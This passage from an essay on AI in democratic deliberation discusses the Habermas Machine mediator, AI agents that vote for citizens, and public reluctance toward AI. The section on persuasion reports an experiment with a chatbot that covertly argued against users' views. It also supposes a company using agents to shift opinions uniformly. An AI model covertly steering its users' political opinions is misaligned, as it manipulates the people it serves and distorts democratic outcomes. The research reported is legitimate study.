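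The Habermas Machine includes a kind of citizen simulation, in which a model votes on each participant's behalf in an election among the drafts. The participants, however, see the result within minutes and can object to it. When the researchers removed parts of the system to find out what made its statements popular, the simulated election mattered most. A fairly small reward model trained on people's rankings also predicted preferences better than a much larger general-purpose model.

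In the 2024 experiments, British participants worked in groups of up to five. They endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and the machine wrote its statements in seconds while the mediators took several minutes. Groups were less divided afterwards, and they liked the revised statements better than the first ones. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minority views extra weight. The researchers got similar results with a representative sample of the UK population. The models they used are now several generations old, and they were assessing their own system.

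Tessler and colleagues, several of whom built the machine, suggest that mediators like it could ease Fishkin's trilemma by letting far more people deliberate on equal terms. They would seat 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and then one for the whole group. Residents could inspect all 111 statements and see where a point had dropped out. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows yet how well this would work, and that large groups might end up with short, bland statements. Habermolt's winning statements are already short and bland.

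Governments have begun to use other tools of this kind. In 2025, besides the consultation in Bowling Green, Washington, D.C.'s technology office deployed a platform called Deliberation.io to involve residents in AI policy. Stanford's platform for deliberative polls keeps people in closer contact by having them talk by video while software moderates. In a 2023 study cited by Tessler and colleagues, participants rated these discussions about as highly as ones with human moderators.

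Users of the Habermas Machine never talk to one another. Tessler and colleagues think this may make people franker, but accept that it may also deprive them of the trust and empathy that grow in face-to-face discussion. Lazar and Manuali doubt that AI mediation would work as well in real politics as in the experiments they reviewed. Participants in those experiments resembled jurors with little personal stake in the question, and they may have approved some statements only because vague wording hid disagreement. People also cannot check how a language model arrived at a compromise, whereas the losers of a majority vote can check the count. The same criticism applies when a language model merges agents' positions into a text.

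Mediation addresses the objection about agency better than personal agents do, because people write the opinions and judge the result themselves. It only partly addresses the other two objections, because people respond to one another through a machine. It also takes much more of their time. Each question in the 2024 experiments took about 15 minutes, so a ballot of 300 questions would take 75 hours, compared with just under three hours for someone whose agent seldom consults them.

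To save time, a city of a million could invite a different random sample of a thousand residents to discuss each question. Only about 26 per cent of residents would then take part in any of the three hundred discussions (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰).

Residents could also use both tools. If the nurse has ten hours a year for politics, she can join 40 mediated discussions and leave the other 260 to her agent. She would be present where she cares most and lose the benefits of taking part only on questions she would probably have ignored. But each discussion would then mix a few people with many agents. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, some participants speaking for themselves found it hard to keep up with the AI agents.

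### Whether AI puts people off

Mediation keeps people present only if they are willing to take part, and the use of AI may discourage them. In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 Germans for *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025). Each respondent read a description of a public discussion in which AI did three of the six tasks involved in running it, chosen at random, and people did the other three. The tasks included summarising contributions and checking facts. Respondents then rated how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the discussion to be.

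When AI did the task, interest fell by about 0.15 standard deviations and expected quality by about 0.22. These effects were small and concentrated among more sceptical respondents, while those who saw large benefits in AI showed little or no reluctance. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn that this could open a new divide in participation, distinct from the familiar ones of education and income. Respondents also disliked the use of AI to summarise and structure arguments more than its use to check facts, yet any scheme with very large numbers of participants or agents depends on AI to summarise.

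The survey measured interest in a hypothetical discussion with AI facilitators, so it is only indirect evidence about personal agents. Someone who dislikes AI moderators might dislike an AI spokesman even more, or might welcome one because she would not have to attend. People may also become less reluctant with experience. In the 2024 trials of the Habermas Machine, participants frequently said they liked the process, though people who sign up for such experiments are probably less sceptical than average. Opinion also varies by country. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey in which 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, compared with 31 per cent of Britons and more than 75 per cent of Chinese respondents.

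If AI sceptics decline to have agents, the agents' combined votes will differ from public opinion on issues where sceptics disagree with people who have agents, as they might well on facial recognition cameras. A town that used agents would therefore need to keep its hearings and paper forms, and count the views gathered through them alongside the agents' votes.

### What an agent does to its user's opinions

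People who do appoint an agent will discuss politics with it, and those conversations may change their views. The best evidence on how much an ordinary chatbot can change people's views comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

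Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by the equivalent of one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while one open conversation moved them by the equivalent of 21 points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now persuades people better than human experts do in open debate. But Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot cannot force anyone into such a debate, and they conclude that short experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy.

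This is less reassuring for political agents than for chatbots in general. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails seldom discusses economic policy with it, whereas a political agent is designed to interview its user about such things. She expects the questions and has a reason to answer them. An honest agent would not argue with her, but even a neutral conversation can shift her opinions. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people discussed an issue aloud with a language model. Their opinions moved by 0.37 points relative to a control group, on a scale from −5 to 5, even when the model had no instructions to push them either way, and by up to 0.96 points when it was instructed to argue for one side.

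The direction of the influence matters as well as its size. The covert chatbot argued against each user's view, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions, and much of its effect on the overall vote would cancel out. A company that wanted a particular result would push everyone the same way. A one-point shift could then change the outcome of only very close votes, but even a quarter of the 21-point shift would change the outcome of many.

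An agent's record of a user's opinion can also outlast the agent's influence on that opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Suppose interviews raise users' support for the flats by ten percentage points, and the agents record the answers. If 40 per cent of the effect lasts, support a month later is four points higher than before the interviews, but the profiles still show it ten points higher. Agents voting from those profiles would overstate support by six points, even though each had recorded its user's answer correctly.
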